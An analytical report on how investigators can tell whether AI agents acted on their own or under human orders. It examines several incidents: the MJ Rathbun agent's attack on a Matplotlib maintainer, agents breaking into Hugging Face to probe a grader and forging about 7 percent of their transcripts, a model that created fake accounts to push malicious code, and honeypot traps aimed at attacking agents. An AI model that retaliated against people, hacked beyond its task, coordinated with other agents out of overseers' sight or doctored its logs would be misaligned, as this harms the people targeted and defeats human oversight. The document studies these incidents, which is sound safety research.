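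A small live deployment of the traps has caught real attackers. In one attempt, the traps identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, a combination the researchers had not used in their experiments. But little public data of this kind exists. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe knowledge of attacking agents' signatures as "almost entirely lacking". They recommend that people who already run honeypots start recording agents' activity.

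### What investigators would look for

Traps help only if the intruder enters one. After most break-ins, investigators have to judge from the damage and the logs. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues asked specialists how they might recognise an AI system acting outside human control. The study came from Arcadia Impact, which runs an AI governance research programme, and drew on 14 anonymous interviews. Three of the interviewees (a cybersecurity specialist, a threat-modelling researcher and an AI safety researcher) assessed behavioural signatures.

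They considered timing the least reliable clue. The cybersecurity practitioner said that attackers had long ago learned to randomise their timing, once defenders began looking for regularity. The threat researcher expected a rogue AI to keep human working hours. The safety researcher said that an agent with no deadline might have nothing to disguise, because it could divide a large task into ordinary steps and carry them out at an ordinary pace.

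Decision patterns ranked in the middle. A single step, such as the response to a blocked connection, looks much the same whether or not a person directed it, but differences might appear over a whole attack. Human criminals often buy stolen passwords or share infrastructure, while an AI could do everything itself and leave no trail in criminal marketplaces. An AI might also make choices that no sensible attacker would. The safety researcher gave the example of an AI that tried to submit fabricated research to an open-source project.

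All three put the most trust in outputs, meaning what the intruder produced and how well it fitted the apparent aim. They suggested two main signs:

- *Doing far more than the task needs.* A person who wants to conceal what some code does might disguise one function and rename a few variables. The practitioner thought an autonomous AI might disguise the entire codebase, because it does not get tired or bored.
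- *Great skill spent on a trivial aim.* An attack at the level of a state intelligence service would be out of place against a target with few defences and little of value.

Both signs are better for telling an AI from a person working by hand than for telling an autonomous agent from a directed one. A model that tends to overdo things will also overdo tasks that a person has ordered. An operator who asks an agent to disguise one function may get a disguised codebase, and the attack would still be human-directed even though the agent did the extra work on its own.

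Judging whether an agent went beyond its task also requires knowing what the task was. Bollinger and colleagues describe an Amazon coding agent that received a routine task and decided to delete and rebuild an entire system, causing a 13-hour outage. People inside the company could compare the deletion with the request, but an outsider who saw only the outage could not tell whether the agent had exceeded its instructions or followed reckless ones.

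The second sign is likely to weaken as skill becomes cheaper. Skill used to indicate how much an attacker cared about a target, but when the attacker uses a capable agent, it may indicate only which model they had. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers may soon be able to rent expert-level hacking by the hour. A bored teenager could then direct a very sophisticated attack at a school website for almost nothing.

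### An objection to the search for differences

Bollinger and colleagues also interviewed a software engineer who had built AI products and thought it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people. Agents increasingly use the same devices, browsers and accounts as their owners. The engineer recommended treating an agent like any human intruder and focusing on whether its outputs are harmful.

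This advice is sensible for someone trying to stop a break-in, because they have to fix the same vulnerability whoever is exploiting it. The practitioner told the researchers that this is why security teams do not currently record whether an attack involved AI. But the advice does not help someone who has to assign responsibility afterwards, or a researcher who wants to know what models do without orders. The engineer was also discussing traces that defenders collect passively, whereas the shibboleth traps show that defenders who design the encounter can learn a good deal about the software they are dealing with.

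Other interviewees questioned whether the categories are separate. The practitioner, who had always carried out attacks through software, suspected that a mix of person and AI would become the normal way to work. The safety researcher expected many incidents in which a person sets a broad task and the agent chooses methods that nobody requested or authorised.

The ratings are informed guesses from three people, and Bollinger and colleagues did not test them on any attacks. When the study appeared on 23 June 2026, there was no confirmed case of a fully autonomous AI attack to compare them with. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines events that began three days later, in which OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The ratings are still hard to check because records are lacking. If security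 teams do not record which attacks involved AI, nobody can count how often autonomous or human-directed attacks were unusually thorough.

### The person who set the task

In their main experiment, Pasquini and colleagues gave every agent one of seven offensive tasks, such as collecting passwords, and let it choose the steps. The traps could identify the model very accurately, but they did not show whether anyone had given it such a task.

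The researchers wanted their method to work whatever the attacker's aim, so they also tested it on kinds of task left out of the training data. Combined accuracy did not fall. This is useful for identifying models, but it means the result depends little on the agent's instructions. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that an intruder's traces might also reveal its intent, but they did not test this.

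The same gap would appear in a real campaign. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an operation, detected by Anthropic in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Agents carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work. A honeypot among the targets could have correctly detected a language model responding at machine speed, even though people had launched the operation.

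The request for the agent's original instructions is the part of Palisade's experiment that bears most directly on who made the decisions. A truthful answer might have shown whether an operator had named the target or set only a broad goal. But the request failed in the session with the 1.7-second median, and agents may not answer truthfully. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, agents gave at least one false model name in 32 percent of attacks without being told to lie. Invented instructions would be harder to spot than an invented name, because the defender has no list of real instructions to check them against.

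Obeying hidden text is therefore evidence that a model is involved, but a person may be involved too. In one campaign that Pasquini and colleagues cite, the security company Palo Alto Networks identified both the model and the harness without a trap, because the attacker had accidentally exposed the agent's session logs and configuration files. Such logs can also contain the operator's messages, which a honeypot does not record.

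## A disputed case: the agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Outsiders have more evidence about this case than about most. The agent's code, comments and blog posts were public, its target published data on its activity, and its operator eventually made a statement. People still disagree about whether anyone told the agent to attack.

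### The attack and the operator's statement

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language, with about 130 million downloads a month. Anyone can propose a change to its code by opening a pull request, which a maintainer then accepts or closes. As Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainers had received so many poor AI-generated proposals that they now required each proposal to involve a human who could show they understood the changes.

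The agent, using a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, proposed replacing one function with a faster one in three places, and reported a 36 percent speed-up. Willison (2026) noted that the agent was responding to an issue labelled "Good first issue", and that the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on its profile suggested it was running on OpenClaw. Shambaugh had written up the issue so that a beginner could learn by making the change. He closed the request, explaining that the issue was for human contributors. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to justify the change, whoever submitted it.

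The agent commented on the closed request, linking to a blog post of about 1,100 words and adding the line "Judge the code, not the coder", which Willison quotes. The post accused Shambaugh of insecurity, and of hypocrisy because Matplotlib had accepted similar improvements from him. Cyber Magazine (2026) quotes one line from the post: "He tried to protect his little fiefdom."

A second post on the agent's blog, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), is a log of the episode. According to the log, two hours passed between the code submission and the public fight. The log also lists the commands the agent used to look up Shambaugh's profile and past contributions. The agent first posted its link with a wrong address, then deleted the comment and tried again. Among its lessons, the agent listed "Research is weaponizable", and it planned to document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor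 rights".

The agent soon published an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh published his own account on 12 February and then asked readers for plots of the agent's activity. Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet that showed how to collect the data, and Shambaugh gathered a fuller set. He also asked people running OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs.

Six days after the attack, an anonymous person posted on the agent's blog, saying they were its operator. They called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs, schedule its own reminders to check GitHub, and blog often about its work. They also said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes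 their apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

### Shambaugh's odds

After reading the statement, Shambaugh set out three explanations and gave his odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it | 75% |
| The operator told the agent to write it, or saw it happening and approved | 20% |
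| A person wrote it while pretending to be an agent, or prompted it in a chat session | 5% |

He calls an attack that the operator ordered or approved "semi-autonomous", but it would be human-directed, however much of the work the agent did.

To support the possibility of an impostor, Shambaugh cited a Tsinghua University study as showing that humans masquerading as bots produced 54 percent of Moltbook activity. The study, Li's *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that 54.8 percent of classifiable authors had irregular timing. It did not measure how much activity came from such humans, so it gives no reason to raise or lower the 5 percent.

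Much of the other evidence makes an impostor less likely but doesn't help decide whether the operator gave an order. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the probabilities start at 40 percent for an agent acting alone, 40 percent for an agent directed by its operator, and 20 percent for an impostor. A clue that is 20 times as likely with an agent as with an impostor changes them to about 49, 49 and 1 percent, so the first two explanations are still equally likely.

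Shambaugh's odds of 75 to 20 mean he considers an agent acting alone 3.75 times as likely as one acting on orders. Someone who started with even odds between the two would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 3.75 to agree with him.

### Fifty-nine hours of activity

The data show the account active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came about 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

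The activity record is good evidence against one person doing everything by hand, since that person would have had to stay awake for nearly two and a half days. It also suggests that nobody was approving every step. But the record would look the same whether or not the operator sent an order during those 59 hours, since sending one takes only seconds. It would also look the same if the operator had told the agent on Tuesday to hit back at anyone who got in its way, a possibility Shambaugh raises.

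The 8-hour mark would be more informative if outsiders knew where the operator lived. Eight hours after an evening start is the middle of the night, so an operator in the time zone where it was evening would probably have been asleep, while one on another continent might have been awake. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt.

He also tried plotting the agent's activity by time of day. This failed because the agent was often responding to other people, so the plot seemed to show when GitHub users in the United States were active.

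If the log's two-hour figure is right, an operator angered by the rejection had less than two hours to order the attack, which was enough time for someone who was paying attention. The operator said that the agent sometimes messaged them about comments on its pull requests, and that they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

### Speed and style

The agent researched Shambaugh's history and wrote back-to-back posts of about 1,000 words, with obvious factual errors of the kind language models make. Shambaugh argues that no human could have done this manually in the time. That is persuasive against someone writing by hand, but his third explanation also covers a person prompting a chatbot, who could have produced the posts just as quickly. The long stretch of regular activity is better evidence against a person using a chatbot. So are the tool errors in the log, such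 as having to use the full path to GitHub's command-line program, which are typical of an agent running its own commands.

None of this shows whether the agent was acting alone or following an order, because an agent told to "look into him and write something" would run the same searches at the same speed.

The writing style also doesn't show whether the operator requested the attack. Shambaugh contrasts the dashes, bold type, lists and short lead-in questions in the agent's posts with the spelling mistakes and wandering argument in the operator's statement. A model probably wrote the posts and a person probably wrote the statement, but the model would have used its usual style even if the operator had requested the attack.

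The operator's statement also has curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight ones. This suggests to Shambaugh that the operator wrote the statement in a word processor and copied it over. That is consistent with the statement and the posts having different writers. But it also confirms that a person could publish on the agent's blog, so the operator may have been able to do so on the day of the attack.

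A reader who commented on Shambaugh's post as Évelyne thought the attack departed too far from the tone and concerns of the rest of the blog. Évelyne suspected the operator was role-playing through the agent and took the agent's rejection personally. Comparing the attack with the agent's other posts is more relevant to who ordered it than looking for signs of machine writing. However, Shambaugh had turned the agent down for being an AI, and a model may well write differently about that than about fixing bugs.

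### Who wrote the persona file?

The operator published the agent's persona file, SOUL.md. OpenClaw's default version includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." MJ Rathbun's version read, "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It also told the agent to have strong opinions, to champion free speech, and not to stand down or let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Shambaugh found it easy to see how an agent with these beliefs would attack someone who rejected its code. He was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it used none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

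The attack fits the file less neatly than Shambaugh suggests. The file also contains the instructions "Don't be an asshole" and "Charm over cruelty" and makes brevity mandatory, yet the agent wrote 1,100 hostile words. Still, a model told not to stand down is probably more likely to retaliate without an order than one with the default file. It is also probably more likely to obey an order to retaliate, and an operator who enjoys that tone may be more likely to give one. If the file is genuine, it is therefore only modest evidence that the agent acted alone.

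The file may not be genuine. The agent had posted a copy on its blog that matched the file except that it lacked the last several lines. But the operator controlled the machine that both copies came from, so the match is not independent confirmation.

Shambaugh's 75 percent covers two versions of events, and he doesn't give separate odds for each. In one, the operator wrote the combative file, and the attack was a predictable result of carelessness. In the other, the agent gradually rewrote the file, as suggested in OpenClaw's template, and became hostile. He thinks the operator wrote some of the lines and the agent wrote others.

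The operator said they did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file or changed, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Yet both rules look as if a person wrote them. The free-speech rule contains the misspelling "ammendment", an error that language models rarely make unless they are copying. The rule about not standing down is the only one with curly apostrophes in the file as Shambaugh reproduced it. Curly apostrophes also led him to think the operator had written the statement in a word processor. Someone may have written this rule elsewhere and pasted it in.

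This evidence is weak, because an agent can copy a stranger's text with its spelling and punctuation intact, and apostrophes often change when text moves between programs. But it suggests that the operator wrote the two rules whose origin they could not explain. Other lines read more like a model's work. In one, the text switches from addressing the agent to using the agent's voice: "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so."

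These rules include no instruction to write a post about Shambaugh or anyone else, so an attack that followed from them alone would be autonomous, whoever wrote them. In an earlier post, Shambaugh had counted an instruction in the file to retaliate "if someone crosses it" as human prompting, which seems right, but the published file contains no such instruction. Who wrote the rules mainly affects what the operator is to blame for. Writing a belligerent persona and leaving it unsupervised is a different kind of carelessness from failing to notice that a milder one has changed. Safety researchers would also be more interested in an agent that became hostile by rewriting its own rules than in one that followed a hostile persona it was given.

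### The operator's account

In a short series of denials, the operator wrote, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Taken literally, this is a confession, but the operator most likely left out the word "not", because in the lines before and after it they deny ordering the attack or reviewing it.

Even a clear denial would be weak evidence, because an operator who had ordered the attack would probably deny it too. Some of the details are more convincing because they are unflattering. Someone inventing a defence might have claimed to supervise the agent responsibly instead of admitting to "you respond, dont ask me". But the claim that most replies were only five to ten words long is not evidence that the operator didn't order the attack, since an order such as "Write a post exposing him" takes only five words.

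The statement also implies that the operator directed part of what happened. They had told the agent to blog frequently and document its dealings on GitHub, and they usually told it to answer comments itself. Some post about the rejected code was therefore close to what they had asked for. If the statement is true, the agent investigated Shambaugh and attacked his character without being told to.

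The agent later wrote in a GitHub comment that it had received guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and to stop wasting tokens on arguments, but only after the attack. This supports the operator's claim not to have steered it beforehand. However, the operator said that their only response to news of the negative feedback was "you should act more professional". The agent also wrote, in effect, that it had deployed itself and given itself the guidance, and Shambaugh advises against relying much on the comment. One of his readers said that strangers had by then planted many prompt injections on the agent's blog and code pages, which may have influenced what it wrote.

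Another reader asked whether a stranger had prompted the agent to attack, a possibility that Shambaugh's three explanations don't cover. No evidence for it has emerged, but if it happened, a human directed the attack without the operator being involved.

Shambaugh also lists the operator's six-day silence after the attack as evidence that they directed it, since someone sorry for an accident might have come forward sooner. But an operator who was merely careless would have had reason to hide too, once thousands of people were angry. He suggests that nobody was watching the agent, because the attack stayed online after the apology. The operator says, though, that they were receiving the agent's reports and told it to behave more professionally, so they could have had the post removed.

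Shambaugh thinks the apology and the lack of further attacks seem inconsistent with trolling. They are weak evidence at best, because a troll who had already attracted worldwide attention would not have needed a second attack. The apology also may not have been the agent's own idea, if the instruction to act more professionally came before it.

Someone created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN one to two hours after the story began to spread on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Profiting from the coin is a possible motive for staging the attack, but Shambaugh thinks opportunists unconnected with the agent more likely created the coin. A coin created before the attack would have been much stronger evidence of a plan.

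Together, the persona file, the unflattering admissions and the agent's comment lean towards an agent acting alone, but they don't easily support a combined ratio as high as 3.75. Shambaugh's 75 percent estimate probably depends heavily on a prior judgement that such an agent could easily attack someone unprompted, and that few operators would have targeted an unknown volunteer over a small code change.

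### Would the answer matter?

Commenters under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), which links to Shambaugh's posts, were more doubtful. Daniel Feenberg wrote, "We don't know it is 'autonomous' unless we see the prompt." Clive Robinson doubted that any current major model would do this without some prompting from a user. Winter replied that people with experience of OpenClaw considered it entirely possible. That reply addresses Robinson's doubt about capability but not Feenberg's objection, because an agent capable of acting alone could still have been told to do this.

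Feenberg went too far in adding that there was no evidence of the AI acting without supervision, since it is unlikely that anyone supervised 59 hours of activity step by step. Feenberg has a stronger case on the attack itself, because the public clues would all look much the same if the operator had sent one short message. Investigators would need complete private logs to settle the matter, because an operator who published a prompt could leave out the message that mattered.

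Shambaugh thinks people care too much about whether the operator ordered the attack. If the operator did, he argues, one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people and be almost impossible to trace. If the agent acted unprompted, software chose to attack a human who stood in its way. The target suffers the same harm in both cases. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog.

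A reader called "ag" objected that it matters a great deal who was responsible, because leaving this unclear lets people pass off deliberate abuse as a malfunction. Ag also questioned Shambaugh's point that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post on their own websites, arguing that an operator would not need to request a hit piece and could instead ask for an emotional response arguing against discrimination.

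Shambaugh is right that victims need protection and a way to trace operators whichever explanation is true. But he also presents the case as the first known example of a misaligned AI doing harm outside a test, and that claim depends on whether the agent decided to attack on its own. If the operator asked for the attack, the case shows that a model will help to harass someone on request, which is a serious failure of its safeguards but a different problem from deciding to harass someone unprompted.

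### After February

Finding out soon became less likely. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported on 21 February that the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely" and that the operator was deleting its virtual machine and server. Any logs stored only there are probably gone. The operator had also switched between models from several companies so that none of them would see everything the agent did, so each company's records would be incomplete. Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account, but the account holds only its public actions.

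Later coverage has often treated the attack as the agent's own decision. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* calls it "retribution" by the agent, and Cyber Magazine wrote in September that the rejection "sent it spiralling". In November, the researcher J. Nathan Matias asked for examples of agents used for harassment and linked to Shambaugh's first post. Matias (2026) was more careful, and expected both "unintentional & directed harassment" to become more common. Nobody appears to have published the agent's prompts or session logs.

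## Logs, replays and identity records

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that public evidence can never show whether an agent acted on its own. They call this the agent attribution problem and argue that better classifiers will not solve it. Any post that an agent wrote unprompted could have had the same text, timing, votes and replies if the agent's operator had privately told it to write about that topic, in that forum's style, at about that time. Outsiders can't see private instructions, so they can't rule out that there was one.

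### A hidden instruction

If this argument made every public clue worthless, each clue would have a likelihood ratio of 1. But the argument shows only that a directed agent *could* have produced the post. The ratio also depends on how likely an operator was to give the instruction:

likelihood ratio = P(post | nobody asked for it) / P(post | a person directed the agent)

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent would write a certain post 2 percent of the time if left alone, and always writes it when told to.

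| Directing operators who would order this post | Probability of the post if directed | Likelihood ratio for autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 50 | 2% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

The first row might describe an advertisement for the operator's own app, and the last row a long, dull argument about file formats. Zerhoudi and colleagues are right that an instruction could explain either post, but few people would ask for the argument, so it is better evidence of autonomy. Nobody knows how many operators would ask for a striking post such as a manifesto, so its ratio could be above or below 1, and a cautious analyst would treat it as close to 1.

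As an exception, the researchers consider an agent's response to an unexpected event more likely to be autonomous if it comes faster than a person could write and send an instruction. A slow response doesn't show whether a person was involved. Even a fast response rules out only an instruction sent after the event, since the agent could still be following one it was given earlier.

### Populations and the cost of giving orders

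Zerhoudi and colleagues say that groups of agents can differ measurably even if nobody can classify individual posts. They collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 Moltbook agents and scored each agent on five signals: karma (the site's reputation score), a verified email address, the ratio of followers to accounts followed, a link to an owner, and the ratio of comments to posts. They compared the top 40 percent of agents with the bottom 40 percent. The top group took part in more communities and varied its style more. Its burstiness was −0.02, close to random timing, compared with −0.33 for the bottom group.

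With about 18,750 agents in each group, the researchers could measure such differences precisely. They cite Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent measurements between 0 and 1 is likely to fall from the true average:

P(error of at least t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

For n = 18,750 and an error of one percentage point (t = 0.01), the limit is about 4.7 percent.

Precision doesn't help identify who directed the agents, though, because the groups differ in validation signals and nobody knows which contained more human-directed agents. The gap in burstiness may also come partly from short records. Agents that post three times at random have an average burstiness of about −0.39, and the group with lower burstiness posted less. Researchers can't estimate the share of directed posts without knowing how directed and autonomous agents behave, and Moltbook lacks that ground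 truth.

The time needed to give orders does little to weaken the hidden-instruction argument, even on a large scale. If dictating a post takes 30 seconds, dictating all 370,737 would take about 3,090 hours. For the 18,651 owners in Li's Moltbook data, that is an average of about ten minutes each over twelve days. Dictating the 3.9 million comments at the same rate would take each owner another 1.7 hours on average.

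The time a person needs to direct an agent matters more for very busy accounts. The four accounts that flooded Moltbook on 5 February posted 118,199 comments that day, which would have taken 985 hours to dictate. A person could still have directed them all with one sentence, since an order to a thousand agents can take no longer to write than an order to one. But a short order leaves most of the details open, so the more an agent does on one instruction, the smaller the share the person can have specified.

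### What a log can settle

Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes no access to an agent's configuration. With access, an investigator can look for the instruction behind an action. A language model works from its training and the text it receives, so a complete log of that text would include any instruction the model followed. The log would contain the operator's messages, the persona file, the agent's notes, and whatever the agent read on websites or received from other agents. It would also record what the model wrote and which tools it used.

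A complete log with no instruction specifying the action is strong evidence that the action was autonomous, but it is hard to establish that a log is complete.

Anthropic used its own logs to describe the Claude Code espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025. Agents did most of the work, but Anthropic estimated that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from one stage to the next, and decided which stolen data to keep. The campaign was therefore human-directed, although between approvals Claude carried out long sequences of steps, many of which nobody had specified.

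The logs also show that prompts alone can be misleading about a user's purpose. The attackers' messages recorded what they wanted Claude to do, but the attackers falsely claimed that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests.

Some security specialists doubted Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked in Ars Technica why models would do what attackers wanted 90 percent of the time when other users got refusals and errors. Others complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that defenders would need to check its claims. Anthropic also corrected its first announcement, which had said the attack made thousands of requests per second.

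Tentler questions how much of the work Claude did, but the campaign would be just as human-directed if Claude had done less. The lack of published evidence is a more serious problem. Anthropic held the logs, chose what to release and had a commercial interest in how people saw its model, so readers had to trust its account of how the work was divided between Claude and people.

### The Hugging Face break-in

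Outside investigators got much better access after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, traces what became public and when. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had been inside its systems. Five days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI jointly attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Hugging Face then published a timeline of about 17,600 actions spanning four and a half days.

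That is nearly three actions a minute, day and night, so Hugging Face had good reason to conclude that software was doing the work. But the company's records could not show what anyone had told the software to do. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI's early explanation was that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark.

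Wijk and colleagues, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and reached a different conclusion about the motive. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

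The transcripts showed that OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and told them to use only a specified weakness in each practice target. The instructions did not call for an attack on Hugging Face. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The attack was autonomous by the definition used for other agents' actions.

The agents' reasoning also showed why they wanted to get in. Many had been given an exercise that was accidentally impossible. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answers, but believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an outsider trying to explain the attack would have had to guess that the agents believed there was one.

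### Orders from other agents

An agent on the board could be acting for another agent rather than for a person or itself. One agent, PHASEONE[big], sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10 percent of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from PHASEONE[big], either directly or through other agents.

An agent that carried out such an assignment was following an order that no person had given. For questions of human responsibility, its action was autonomous, although the agent had not come up with it on its own. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the agents may have treated messages on the board as instructions. Investigators who read only one agent's log might find an order and wrongly conclude that a person sent it, so they have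 to trace the message to its source.

### Gaps and forgeries in the records

Agents had tampered with at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, by making it appear that they ran one command while they ran another. The forgeries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, apparently aimed at the automated grader, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing a little activity, partly because resets had erased it. The investigators estimated that they had slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

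Wijk and colleagues could not read all the records themselves, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise them. That model also powered about 5 percent of the attackers. The analysis agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that another agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The researchers spot-checked the work but acknowledged that they had probably missed mistakes.

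OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period covered and could redact non-public information, although the investigators stated that any removal important to their conclusions was noted in the report. The investigation did not cover earlier use of message boards or a later break-in at OpenAI itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation under very restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have access like that of the US agency that investigates air crashes.

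These limits leave much uncertain about how the attack developed, but less about whether a person ordered it, because hundreds of transcripts show agents discovering the board, debating the plan and joining. Forging all those transcripts would have been far harder than the small tests the investigators found.

### Fake accounts in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident later that month. According to its *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July. The agents under test were trying to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. In its technical paper, quoted by Willison, AISI reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two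 challenges.

In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The accounts would have looked to the maintainer much like the work of a human fraudster. AISI had set the task and held the record of the run, so it could tell that nobody had asked the model to create them.

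The records were less clear about what the model believed. According to the technical paper, it is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people. The deception was autonomous either way, but whether the model thought its victim was real affects what the incident reveals about the model. AISI reran the situation to try to find out.

### How a replay works

A replay turns the counterfactual test for human direction into an experiment:

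1. Restore the model, its files and its messages to their state just before the action.
2. Run the model many times from that point and count how often it takes the action.
3. Remove or change one thing, such as an instruction, and run it many times again.
4. Compare the two rates.

Estimating both rates takes many runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21 percent. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. Rare actions are even harder to measure. If an agent does something in one of every 43 runs on average, there is a 36 percent chance that it won't do it at all in another 43 runs. An investigator who removed a suspected order and didn't see the action again could easily blame the order for something the agent sometimes does without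 it.

Nobody had requested the attack, so AISI had no order to remove. It instead varied the situation in simulated copies of the original test. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce how often it attacked (AISI, 2026).

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in these replays Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

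If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the victim was simulated, telling it clearly that the person was real should have made the attacks less common. It didn't, which suggests that the reason in the model's log did not drive its behavior. An agent's written reasoning is therefore useful for learning what it considered, but does not reliably show why it acted. Mythos 5 may instead have disbelieved the statement, and correctly, since the replay was a simulation.

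The same problem affects comparisons between models. Newer Claude models attacked less in AISI's replays and more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the improvement. By contrast, AISI's September 2026 evaluation found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

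### What a replay cannot recover

An exact replay needs the same model. Wijk and colleagues could not question or rerun the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the Hugging Face attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. A replay also has to imitate what other agents and people contributed, such as the maintainer's answers or the message board, and a small early difference can lead to a very different outcome.

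Even perfect replays show only how often an agent behaves a certain way, not what happened in the original incident. Suppose an agent retaliates in 30 of 100 runs without an order and in 95 of 100 with one. It can retaliate without an order, but its operator may still have sent one that day.

The figures are still useful because they supply part of the likelihood ratio. In the MJ Rathbun case, a researcher could give an agent the published persona file, have a maintainer reject its code, and count how often it wrote an attack. A rate of 30 percent would make an unprompted attack easy to believe, while 1 in 10,000 would make it much more likely that a person ordered the attack. The test would be only approximate, because the operator had switched between models and nobody has confirmed that the file is genuine.

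Researchers can also disagree about the causes that a counterfactual test reveals. The discussion of *Why did my model do that?*, a post on diagnosing models' misbehavior, includes a dispute over whether innocent explanations could fully account for OpenAI's o3's behavior in tests where it seemed to underperform deliberately. Removing one line of a prompt may change what a model does because the line was an order, or because its removal cleared up confusion or made the situation look less like a test.

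### Transcripts that users share

Most people who see an agent misbehave don't have the provider's logs or the means to run replays, but they can post screenshots. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched Twitter for such screenshots. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what a model's developers or users intend, and for related behavior such as ignoring instructions.

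The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that matched their search terms and contained an image or a link to a shared chat. A language model screened out about 95 percent. The researchers call the remaining 183,420 posts "transcripts", but the filter was deliberately loose, and many may not contain a transcript. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each post from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming. Merging duplicates among the 895 posts that scored at least 5 left 698 incidents.

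Of these incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, a level that allows partial evidence, minor behavior or doubts about credibility. None scored 9, which requires behavior that is clearly not the result of a user's prompting.

The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. Opus 4.6 agreed with the human consensus slightly better than two human experts agreed with each other (0.77 compared with 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But 52 posts are too few to detect an error rate as low as one in 250. If the model wrongly gave high scores at that rate, those errors would account for about 730 of the 895 high scores.

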